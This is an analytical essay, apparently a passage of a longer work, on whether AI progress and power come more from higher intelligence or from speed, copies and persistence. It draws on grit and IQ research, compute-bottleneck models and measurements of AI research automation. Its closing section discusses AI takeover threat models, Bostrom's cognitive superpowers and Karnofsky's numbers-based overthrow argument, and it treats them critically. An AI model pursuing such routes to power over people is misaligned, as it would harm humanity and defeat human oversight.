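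A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* claims that something similar has happened in science. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. He blames the way science is organised, since researchers can't absorb most of what others publish. A physicist replies that the easy discoveries have already been made. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, while later ones required carefully stacked layers and precisely placed wires. The count is weak evidence for either explanation, because people who compile lists of great advances tend to choose a similar number from each period, which makes output look constant however much science is done.

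### Ability and persistence in people

The psychologist Catharine Cox made an early attempt to compare ability with persistence among highly successful people. Her teacher, Terman (1947), describes how she chose them. She took the top 500 from a list of the most eminent people in history, ranked by how much space biographical dictionaries gave them. She then removed those born before 1450, hereditary aristocrats and others whose fame did not rest on intellectual achievement, which left about 300. Psychologists estimated their IQs from accounts of what they could do at each age in childhood.

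In *Genetic studies of genius*, Cox (1926) also had raters judge her subjects on many character traits, and they stood out for persistence and strength of character as well as mental power. She concluded that people with high but not the highest intelligence and the greatest persistence become more eminent than people with the highest intelligence and somewhat less persistence.

Cox's evidence for this trade-off is weak. Two raters' judgements of the same trait correlated at 0.53 on average, and at only 0.13 for the trait with the lowest agreement. Biographers also tend to describe famous people as persistent, and her sample included nobody who persisted but remained obscure. Selecting only famous people can also create the appearance of a trade-off. If either great ability or great persistence can bring fame, famous people with less of one will tend to have more of the other, even if the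 two are unrelated in everyone else.

Ability still mattered among Cox's subjects. *Eminence, IQ, physical and mental health, and achievement domain* (Simonton and Song, 2009) reanalysed 282 of them and found that eminence rose with estimated IQ. Part of this link may exist because the most eminent people left the fullest records of their childhoods, which gave the psychologists estimating their IQs more achievements to count.

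Critics of IQ often cite Terman's study of 1,528 children with high scores. Nautilus describes two boys who scored below its cutoff and later won Nobel Prizes, the physicists Luis Alvarez and William Shockley. Their success shows that great achievement didn't require a high score on the test, but it is weak evidence about how much ability helps. If a cutoff admitted one child in a hundred, and those children were 20 times as likely as the rest to win a prize, there would still be about five winners below the cutoff for each one above it.

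Research on persistence grew quickly after Duckworth and colleagues (2007) introduced grit, which they defined as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. People rate their own grit on a questionnaire about how hard they work and how long they keep the same interests. In samples that included army cadets, students at a selective university and contestants in a spelling competition, grit explained on average about 4% of the variation in success (a correlation of 0.2). Nautilus' *The Weak Case for Grit* reports that Duckworth later claimed her measure "beats the pants off I.Q." at predicting success in some situations.

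Larger studies don't support such a strong claim. *Much Ado About Grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2016) combined 584 results from 88 samples totaling 66,807 people. Grit correlated only moderately with performance, and the data did not confirm that its two parts, perseverance and consistent interests, form a single broader trait.

Zisman and Ganzach (2020), in *In a Representative Sample Grit Has a Negligible Effect*, compared grit with intelligence in a representative sample of Americans. Intelligence explained 48 to 90 times as much additional variation in educational success as grit did, and 13 times as much in job-market success. Conscientiousness, a broader trait that includes being organised and hard-working, did only about twice as well as grit. These ratios make the difference look larger than it is, because explained variation is the square of a correlation. Measured by correlations,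 intelligence did about 7 to 9 times as well as grit in education and 3.6 times as well in the job market.

Zisman and Ganzach say early results were more favourable to grit because the people in those samples had similar intelligence. If ability has a correlation of 0.5 with success in the whole population, it explains 25% of the variation. At a university whose students vary half as much in ability, the correlation would be about 0.28 and ability would explain only 8%. Grit would look better by comparison, even though ability had strongly affected who got in.

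The same researchers later checked a claim that personality in general predicts education and pay better than intelligence does. In *The claim that personality is more important than intelligence*, Zisman and Ganzach (2022) used five American datasets and one German one, with about 25,600 people in all, and judged the claim greatly exaggerated.

The benefits of ability don't seem to stop at a high threshold either. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in 1971, identified gifted children by giving them a university entrance test at about 13, because an ordinary test for their age would have been too easy to separate them. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) followed 1,975 participants from the top 1% for about 20 years. Within this group, higher scores predicted more doctorates, patents and tenured posts at leading universities, and higher incomes. Better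 opportunities for the highest scorers may explain some of the difference, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only effort matters once a person is clever enough.

### How far these results apply to AI

In the human studies, intelligence usually predicts success better than self-reported persistence does. The studies don't show whether an AI would gain more from ten times the ability or ten times the effort, because no sample contains people who differ by that much.

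If a group of students all studied for between 38 and 42 hours before an exam, their hours would have almost no correlation with their marks, yet a student who studied for 400 hours might do far better. People's capacity for work varies more than the hours in this example, but not by much in absolute terms. The longest practice week that any of the Cleveland violinists reported was about twice the average for the best group. An AI system that makes 10,000 attempts at a problem is far outside the range that any study of grit has covered.

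Human ability may also span only a small part of the possible range. IQ scores can't show whether it does, because they only rank people against one another. Someone with an IQ of 150 does not think twice as well as someone with an IQ of 75, and "ten times the IQ" has no meaning. The results from the top 1% show that more ability still helped at the upper end of the human range, but not how much it would help beyond that range.

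Grit questionnaires also measure something different from an AI's persistence. They ask people to judge their own habits, and a student at a demanding school may compare herself with unusually hard-working classmates. An operator can make an AI system keep trying by allowing it more attempts.

### Where more intelligence stops helping

Economists ask how much output rises when a firm adds one more worker or machine and changes nothing else. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests asking the same about thinking, and calls this the marginal return to intelligence. An air force with too few planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for its cells to grow may gain little from a cleverer scientist.

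In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei lists five factors that could limit what intelligence achieves. The AI he imagines is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, but it also runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His forecasts therefore combine the effects of ability, speed and copying, although the five factors limit each of these differently.

| Limiting factor | What more ability could do | What more effort could do |
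|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Reduce the number of experiments needed or invent faster methods | Run independent experiments side by side |
| Missing data | Learn more from existing data and design better instruments | Collect more data where instruments exist |
| Intrinsic complexity | Very little in chaotic systems | Very little in chaotic systems |
| Human constraints | Design better trials and rules | Prepare applications sooner, but not shorten the wait for consent |
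| Physical law | Find designs closer to the limit | Find designs closer to the limit when tests are cheap |

The first row shows how ability and effort can each save time. Suppose a project needs ten 30-day experiments, each of which depends on the one before. It would take 300 days, no matter how many copies of an AI worked on it. A system that learned enough from each experiment to need only five would finish in 150 days. But if the experiments didn't depend on one another, ten laboratories could run them all in 30 days without any new insight.

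Higher ability makes up for missing data best when the existing data contain an answer nobody has noticed. Amodei doubts that this is true of particle physics, where ingenious theorists already have many theories but lack the measurements to choose among them. A superintelligent physicist might mainly help by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

More thinking, whether smarter or longer, helps least with limits set by chaos and physical law. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only about ten days. Physical laws set absolute limits, but today's technology may be far from many of them.

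Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of the other limits over time. It might replace slow animal experiments with tests on cells, for example, or improve the system of clinical trials. In a forum discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one participant thinks he still underestimates what much smarter systems could do, and asks how anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks have no way around them. This is a fair objection to treating the limits as permanent, but getting around them also takes time. Researchers have to check a new method for testing drugs against the old one before anybody can rely on it.

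Biology is Amodei's main example of high returns to intelligence. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and he thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many successful projects began with little money. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

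This evidence doesn't clearly separate ability from effort. Successful scientists get more money and better students, which helps them succeed again. The delay over CRISPR may show that scientists lacked insight, or that too few of them were looking. Many competent AI systems could review every known biological mechanism for other uses, and they might have noticed this opportunity earlier without being more able than the scientists who eventually did. Amodei also believes that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, which would favour running more copies of an AI as well as making it more intelligent.

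### Whether intelligence is an overwhelming advantage

Even where better thinking produces better answers, it may not bring power. Grace writes that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain it, and she knows of no reason why a difference in intelligence should eventually outweigh differences in all of these. For example, elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. By the estimates she cites, people with an IQ of 130 have a useful but modest earnings advantage over people of average IQ, of roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year.

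Comparisons between animals or between incomes don't test the claim very well. Elephants and gnats barely compete, and neither can design tools to overcome the other's advantages, as people did to overcome those of falcons and whales. Pay is what an employer offers for a person's work, which may be much less than the work is worth. A scientist whose discovery saves millions of lives usually receives a small part of the benefit.

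Grace uses chess to answer the possible objection that people are too similar in ability for its full effect to show. The best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, so under the standard rating formula the worst would score about one point in 100,000 games against the best. She puts the gap between amateur play and random moves at 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range looks large by comparison.

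The chess comparison is less helpful than it seems. At the upper estimate, the gap below amateur play is larger than the whole human range. Chess ratings also reflect years of practice, so they don't show how much people differ in general ability. Chess does show that superior skill can be decisive when both sides start with equal resources and nothing outside the game counts, but Grace's argument is about a world where those conditions rarely hold.

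She also questions how much room for improvement there is above human level. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and the fork can hardly be improved. In a contest, greater skill always helps the side that has it, but equally capable AI systems on the other side may cancel the gain. People with AI tools are also stronger opponents than people alone, so a system would need a larger advantage to overpower them.

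*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a reply on the same forum, disputes this. It argues that AI systems could reason as well as people but about a hundred times as fast, and that nature shows how much room for improvement remains. Its example is the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in every living cell and far surpasses anything engineers can make at that scale.

The point about speed may be right, but it concerns serial speed rather than better thinking. The ribosome is good evidence that much better designs are physically possible, but not that finding them requires higher intelligence, because evolution produced it by trial and error over an immense time, without insight. To find such designs in years, an AI would need higher intelligence unless it could test candidates extremely quickly.

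Grace's case is strongest against the idea that one system slightly more able than any person would quickly take control. It is less reassuring about the long run, because developers will probably keep building more capable systems, and she accepts that these might eventually take power. She also notes that AI systems depend on people for legal rights, money and positions of authority, which people may refuse to grant. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* replies that refusal would work only if society could detect people secretly acting for an AI and enforce the rules despite the profits from breaking them.

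## What each source does to takeoff speed

People can more easily refuse to give AI systems money and authority if takeoff lasts decades rather than months. The speed of takeoff depends largely on what AI adds to AI research, because a system that helps build a better system can start a feedback loop. Tirelessness, speed, copying and better thinking all add to research, but each has different limits.

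### A simple model of AI research

Suppose that a company's rate of progress is proportional to the number of its researchers raised to the power 0.5. A hundred times as many researchers then make progress only ten times as fast, mainly because they duplicate one another's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a manufacturer who doubles every input can always make twice as many goods by repeating the same process. A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds no new results. The exponent of 0.5 is only an illustration, and published models allow any value up to 1.

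Serial speed avoids this loss. A researcher who works a hundred times as fast can read each result before choosing the next experiment, so she doesn't repeat herself. If *N* copies of an AI system each work at *s* times human speed, their effective labour in this model is

*s* × √*N*.

Chips that run 1,000 copies at human speed supply about 32 units of effective labour. If the same chips could run 100 copies at ten times human speed, they would supply 100 units. Longer working hours help in the same way as speed, but they can multiply effective labour by at most 4.6, the ratio of the hours in a whole year to the hours a person works in one.

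Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. How much this limits them depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of one with enough of the other. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, research output is

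2 / (1/*K* + 1/*L*),

where *K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is effective labour, both set to 1 at the start. If *K* stays at 1, ten units of labour raise output to 1.82, and unlimited labour raises it to 2. A company with infinitely many researchers would then do only twice as much research as before, because they would spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments.

The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which unlimited AI labour raises the pace of software progress about 30-fold. The general formula for equal weights is

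((*K*^ρ + *L*^ρ) / 2)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where σ is the elasticity. The table shows research output when computing power stays fixed.

| Effective labour | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 0.83 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 24 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 |

Even in the more favourable case, a company needs a million times as much labour to get most of the way to the ceiling. The advantage of speed over copying also shrinks as computing becomes the limit. At an elasticity of 0.5, the 1,000 slow copies produce 1.94 units of research and the 100 fast ones produce 1.98.

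Better research judgement raises the ceiling on output. If better choices make each experiment five times as informative, the company gets as much from its chips as it would from five times as many. Output then rises from 1 to 1.67 with one unit of labour, and from 1.98 to 9.5 with 100 units. Judgement therefore raises output far more at a company that already has plenty of labour.

One form of judgement is knowing what a small experiment implies about a large model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include this skill as a separate term in their model. A company that can predict results accurately from tests a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. They note that the skill doesn't affect whether progress explodes if AI systems extrapolate no better than people do.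 If each generation of AI systems extrapolates better than the last, computing power limits progress less each time.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also separates coding from research judgement. In its model, coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and judgement determines how much it learns from them. AI might therefore take over coding well before it takes over the choice of experiments. In between, the pace of progress would depend on people's judgement and the supply of chips.

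### How far labour can replace computing power

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and computing between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other. They got an estimate of 2.58 this way, which would mean computing power is no lasting obstacle.

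But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at their current scale did not become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at that scale instead of raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

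An elasticity below 1 makes an explosion driven by software alone very unlikely in this model. It could happen only if ideas became so much easier to find as software improved that human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Both come from 27 yearly observations of four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing as training did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. The higher estimate also falls from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, if the price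 of computing is calculated differently.

In Forethought's example, the threshold matters less for the near future than for the distant one. An elasticity of 0.83 rules out endless acceleration, but a 30-fold increase in pace would still fit a decade of software progress into four months. Companies would need an enormous amount of AI labour to reach that pace, so the increase would probably be spread over a longer period.

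### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and chips. Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee this, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

A short derivation shows the condition. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips supply twice as much research labour. Suppose that *A* grows at a rate proportional to

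*R*^λ / *A*^β,

where *R* is research effort, λ is the power that allows for duplication, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips and experiments are not a limit, *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so it rises over time if λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is the number of times that efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

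Acceleration can sustain itself without being sudden. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, the ratio λ/β is 1.25 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the last. If the first takes six months, ten doublings take about three years and nine months. If β is 0.6 instead, the ratio is 0.83, progress slows down, and ten doublings take about seven years. Although the ratio is above the threshold of 1 in the first case and below it in the second, the two would be hard to tell apart during the first few doublings.

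Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects published estimates of this ratio and adds a new one.

| Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Epoch AI) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
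| Language models (Epoch AI) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but all except one of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Estimates like these usually treat research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

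His own model therefore divides research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. AI can become able to do a larger share of the tasks, or it can do more work per chip on the tasks it already does. Doing more work per chip is like having more copies of the AI. The ability to do a larger share of the tasks may come from higher general ability or from better concentration, which the model doesn't separate.

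Tadepalli shows that sustained acceleration requires progress in both efficiency and the share of tasks AI can do. If efficiency rises but the share grows too slowly, the tasks that only people can do limit the overall pace. If the share rises but efficiency doesn't, a fixed number of AI workers has to cover more and more tasks. Both kinds of progress were fast enough in 49% of his 200,000 simulations, which drew each uncertain quantity from a range of published values. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations.

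Tadepalli's result that the share of tasks that AI can do is growing quickly enough depends on METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Given how the lengths of METR's tasks are distributed, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The rise in METR's horizon from GPT-5 to Claude Mythos Preview would have automated about 86% of what remained. That seems far too high, since METR's tasks are tidier than most research and models reliably fail some tasks well within their horizon.

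The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need, so the 49% applies only if AI labour and the share of tasks it can do are the main limits. Whitfill and Wu could not settle whether they are.

Cunningham and colleagues test the condition with data on what AI adds to research. Their version multiplies three quantities: how much software efficiency rises with research effort, how much AI ability rises with software efficiency, and how much research effort rises with AI ability. Given rough values for the first two, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, raises research output by at least 15%.

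They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's research staff later estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

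The 9% is probably too high for the whole period, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But it is an average, and the latest points may have been worth more than the earlier ones. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they cite one estimate that it rises tenfold. If research inputs had grown no faster than they assume, that estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the observed 9%.

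In a 2026 METR research note, two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They list several bottlenecks that might stop one but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey on whether the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records.

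### Can perspiration compound?

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that AI progress could accelerate even if models never acquire good research judgement. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic claims that AI is automating this work, which it likens to the perspiration in Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration.

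In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, largely because it is hard to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

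The argument supports a large increase in the pace of research better than a compounding one. Suppose that setting directions takes 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly. By Amdahl's law, people who spend all their time setting directions can then steer up to 20 times as much research. In Tadepalli's model, if other work can partly replace direction-setting, with an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is 400 times. Further improvements in coding would not raise either limit. For the acceleration to continue, AI would have to acquire the judgement to take over more and more of the remaining 5%.

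The essay also claims that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because they determine how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly. This is a good reason to doubt that progress needs genius, but it is also a reason to expect that a shortage of chips would limit what many AI researchers could achieve.

Incremental work may run out of easy gains as well. The Decoder reports that METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each 1% gain had taken about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. The AI models started from this improved version, with up to $10,000 each to spend, and made the training only slightly faster. Claude's 52-fold gain on Anthropic's own training task started from code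 with far more room for improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. AI progress might therefore come in spurts, each ending when the parts that AI is good at improving are nearly perfect and the other parts limit further progress.

### Measures of research judgement

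Anthropic has tested whether its models can choose good next steps in research. It took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher chose a direction that turned out to be a detour. It gave each model only the work up to that point and had it propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

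The rise is modest but probably real, since it amounts to about 17 more of the 129 moments. The absolute figures are weak evidence of whether Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, models won only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were like the detours and the rest like the strong choices, a model that won 64% of the first group and 20% of the second would have the better idea about 24% of the time. The judge was also a Claude model, which could favour suggestions that sound like Claude's own.

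The test covers the next step in a project that someone has already chosen. A model that does well on it could save a researcher from a wasted afternoon, but choosing which project to spend the next six months on may be a different skill.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. According to Tadepalli, the index divides the work into 378 categories, weights each by staff time, and rates how far AI has automated it. Anthropic reported that the share Claude led, under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which kinds of work account for the rise.

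Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because if 26% of the work took people no time and they spent the hours saved on the rest, they would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the gain could be larger, but much of it would still depend on how quickly people do their part. Anthropic's engineers have already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that staff have far more ideas than they can pursue.

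OpenAI's data also show heavy use of agents and continued human involvement. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. An agent that needs help once in eight hours can save a researcher most of a day, but it can't work overnight unless someone is awake to help.

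Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's data more pessimistically and finds that the horizon for real research work has been almost flat. On Tadepalli's central estimates, the share of research tasks that AI can do grows fast enough to sustain acceleration only if the horizon doubles at least every 15 months or so. METR's horizons double much faster than that, but a flat horizon in real work would fall far short. A few months of workplace data can't establish a long-term trend, but they measure something closer to the horizon the model depends on.

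### Engineering without research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research questions and asked experts to grade the results. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given unfamiliar data.

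Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and additional computing for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 12 collaborators beforehand, nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. People had to fix only one bug, which was in the harness.

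The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled those the human researchers had started with. But the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the remaining days arguing that no solution existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

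Neither agent was short of time or money when it made these choices, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. A longer run would probably have produced the same paper with more qualifications.

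Some failures, however, were lapses of concentration. The agents forgot the page limit and ignored rules they had acknowledged earlier, such as how long to spend exploring. A better harness might fix these problems, but it is less likely to help an agent recognize when a failed test is too weak to justify giving up.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards reporting negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team consider runaway AI progress unlikely in the near future. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness and saw mostly the same failures, although this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and found a more realistic dataset. More capable models have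 appeared since, so the study is better evidence of which abilities lagged in mid-2026 than of how long the lag will last.

Anthropic disagrees with Kirgis and colleagues mainly about how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues accept that companies might advance without it by improving measurable results step by step. If so, the failure of the agents in their study would slow the search for new methods but not the improvement of current ones.

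### Learning from a slow world

Even an AI with good judgement may have to wait for real-world results to learn from. Anthropic's essay acknowledges that no amount of intelligence can immediately reveal what a drug does over decades of use. AI research is less prone to such delays than medicine because most of its experiments run on computers. But a system that becomes excellent at improving AI software could still lack the experience it needs to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty.

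Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad abilities, which affect the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI might improve extremely quickly at software, games and mathematics but slowly at work without a clear test of success. Progress could also spill over to the broad abilities, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to learn from little experience.

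The forum post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* treats this way of learning as central to takeoff. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The post predicts that AI systems between 2028 and 2032 will reason quickly but learn new things slowly, so they would have no great advantage over people in inventing a better way to learn. A substantially new one might not appear until the 2040s, when an industrial boom caused by the same systems would provide far more resources for research.

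The post says that somebody could invent a better learning method at any time, so such a delay isn't certain. Its argument is weakest if fast reasoning helps a lot with that invention. A system that learns slowly but can run and interpret a thousand small experiments a day might find a better method much sooner than people would. That would again depend on its judgement and the supply of chips.

Bostrom claims that each form of superintelligence could build the others. He distinguishes what a system can do directly from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it can do with technology it invents. A collective of ordinary minds may be unable to solve a problem that needs exceptional insight, but it could in time design a mind that could. On this view, a fast mind, a large group of minds and a better mind all have the same indirect reach.

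Human history offers some support for Bostrom's claim, since many people of limited ability, working over generations, have built machines that outperform them at chess and some kinds of mathematics. But the claim leaves open how long each route takes. If unlimited labour only doubles research output, copies may need decades to design a better mind. They would need much less time if experiments required few resources.

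### Gradual and sudden takeoff

Working without rest is the least likely source of a sudden takeoff. At an elasticity of 0.5, a workforce that never stops produces only about 1.6 times as much research as the same workforce on normal hours. The gain is also one-time, because no later model can work more than 24 hours a day. Better concentration has no such limit. It can keep adding to progress by letting AI take over longer research tasks, as long as those tasks are hard because of their length rather than their difficulty.

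Copying would probably lead to a gradual takeoff if experiments need a lot of computing, since output would then rise roughly as fast as companies can add chips. It could lead to a sudden takeoff if labour easily replaces computing and each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Better software would then let more copies run on the same chips, and those copies would improve the software further. Serial speed would make this loop faster by avoiding duplicated work, but it would not remove a shortage of experiments.

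Higher general ability is the source most likely to cause a sudden change, particularly through research judgement. Better judgement adds most when labour is already plentiful, so its effect depends on when it arrives. If AI first becomes a tireless engineer and acquires good judgement later, the company will already have a vast supply of labour for that judgement to direct. Progress could look gradual for years while people still choose the experiments, then speed up sharply within a single generation of models.

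The last stage of automation could add to this jump. By Amdahl's law, cutting the share of work that only people can do from 10% to 1% raises the maximum pace of research tenfold, and cutting it to zero means people no longer limit the pace. A model that acquires the last few skills may seem only slightly better than its predecessor on most tests but have a much larger effect on research. The jump would be smaller if judgement improves a little with each model, as Anthropic's next-step test suggests it has so far, or if chips become the limit before people do.

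## Which source matters for persuasion, hacking, wealth and strategy

However fast AI improves, it gains power only by doing things such as persuading people, breaking into computers, making money and planning ahead. Two well-known arguments differ on how good an AI would have to be at these things to gain power.

### Superpowers or sheer numbers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers": improving AI, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and creating wealth. A system has one of these if it is far better than people at the task. His argument depends on ability, because such a system could make plans that no person would think of and avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect.

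Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems wouldn't need superpowers to overthrow humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he leaves aside why they would try and argues that systems with roughly human skills, if they worked together, could win by outnumbering people and acquiring more resources.

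He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The first system that can do whatever a person can do from a computer arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of the system's work, or about 317 million years. That is enough for roughly 300 million copies to work for a year each, between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and their research could reduce the computing power that each copy needs.

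Training still takes far more computing power than running a copy, but the size of the gap is less certain because today's leading systems get much of their ability by using more computing power on each task. If a copy needed a hundred times as much computing power as Karnofsky's figure to work at a human level, the 300 million copies would become 3 million.

The training run may also be smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, a large model from early 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 calculations to train. If a model trained with that much computation had human-level skills and needed 10^14 calculations a second to run, the same hardware could run about 147,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky notes that his numbers would be larger if such a model arrived later, which implies that they would be smaller if it arrived earlier.

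His assumption about skills doesn't hold yet. Current models can do some work that takes experts days, but they still fall short on tasks such as designing useful AI evaluations, and every copy would have the same gaps.

Critics have also questioned whether anyone could use so many workers. A trading firm that suddenly gained a million employees would have no jobs or managers ready for them, and any product they invented would still need factories, trials, permits and buyers. At 2021 prices, a training run of 10^30 calculations would have cost about $10 trillion, so a government would probably help pay for it, and rival states would try to match or sabotage it.

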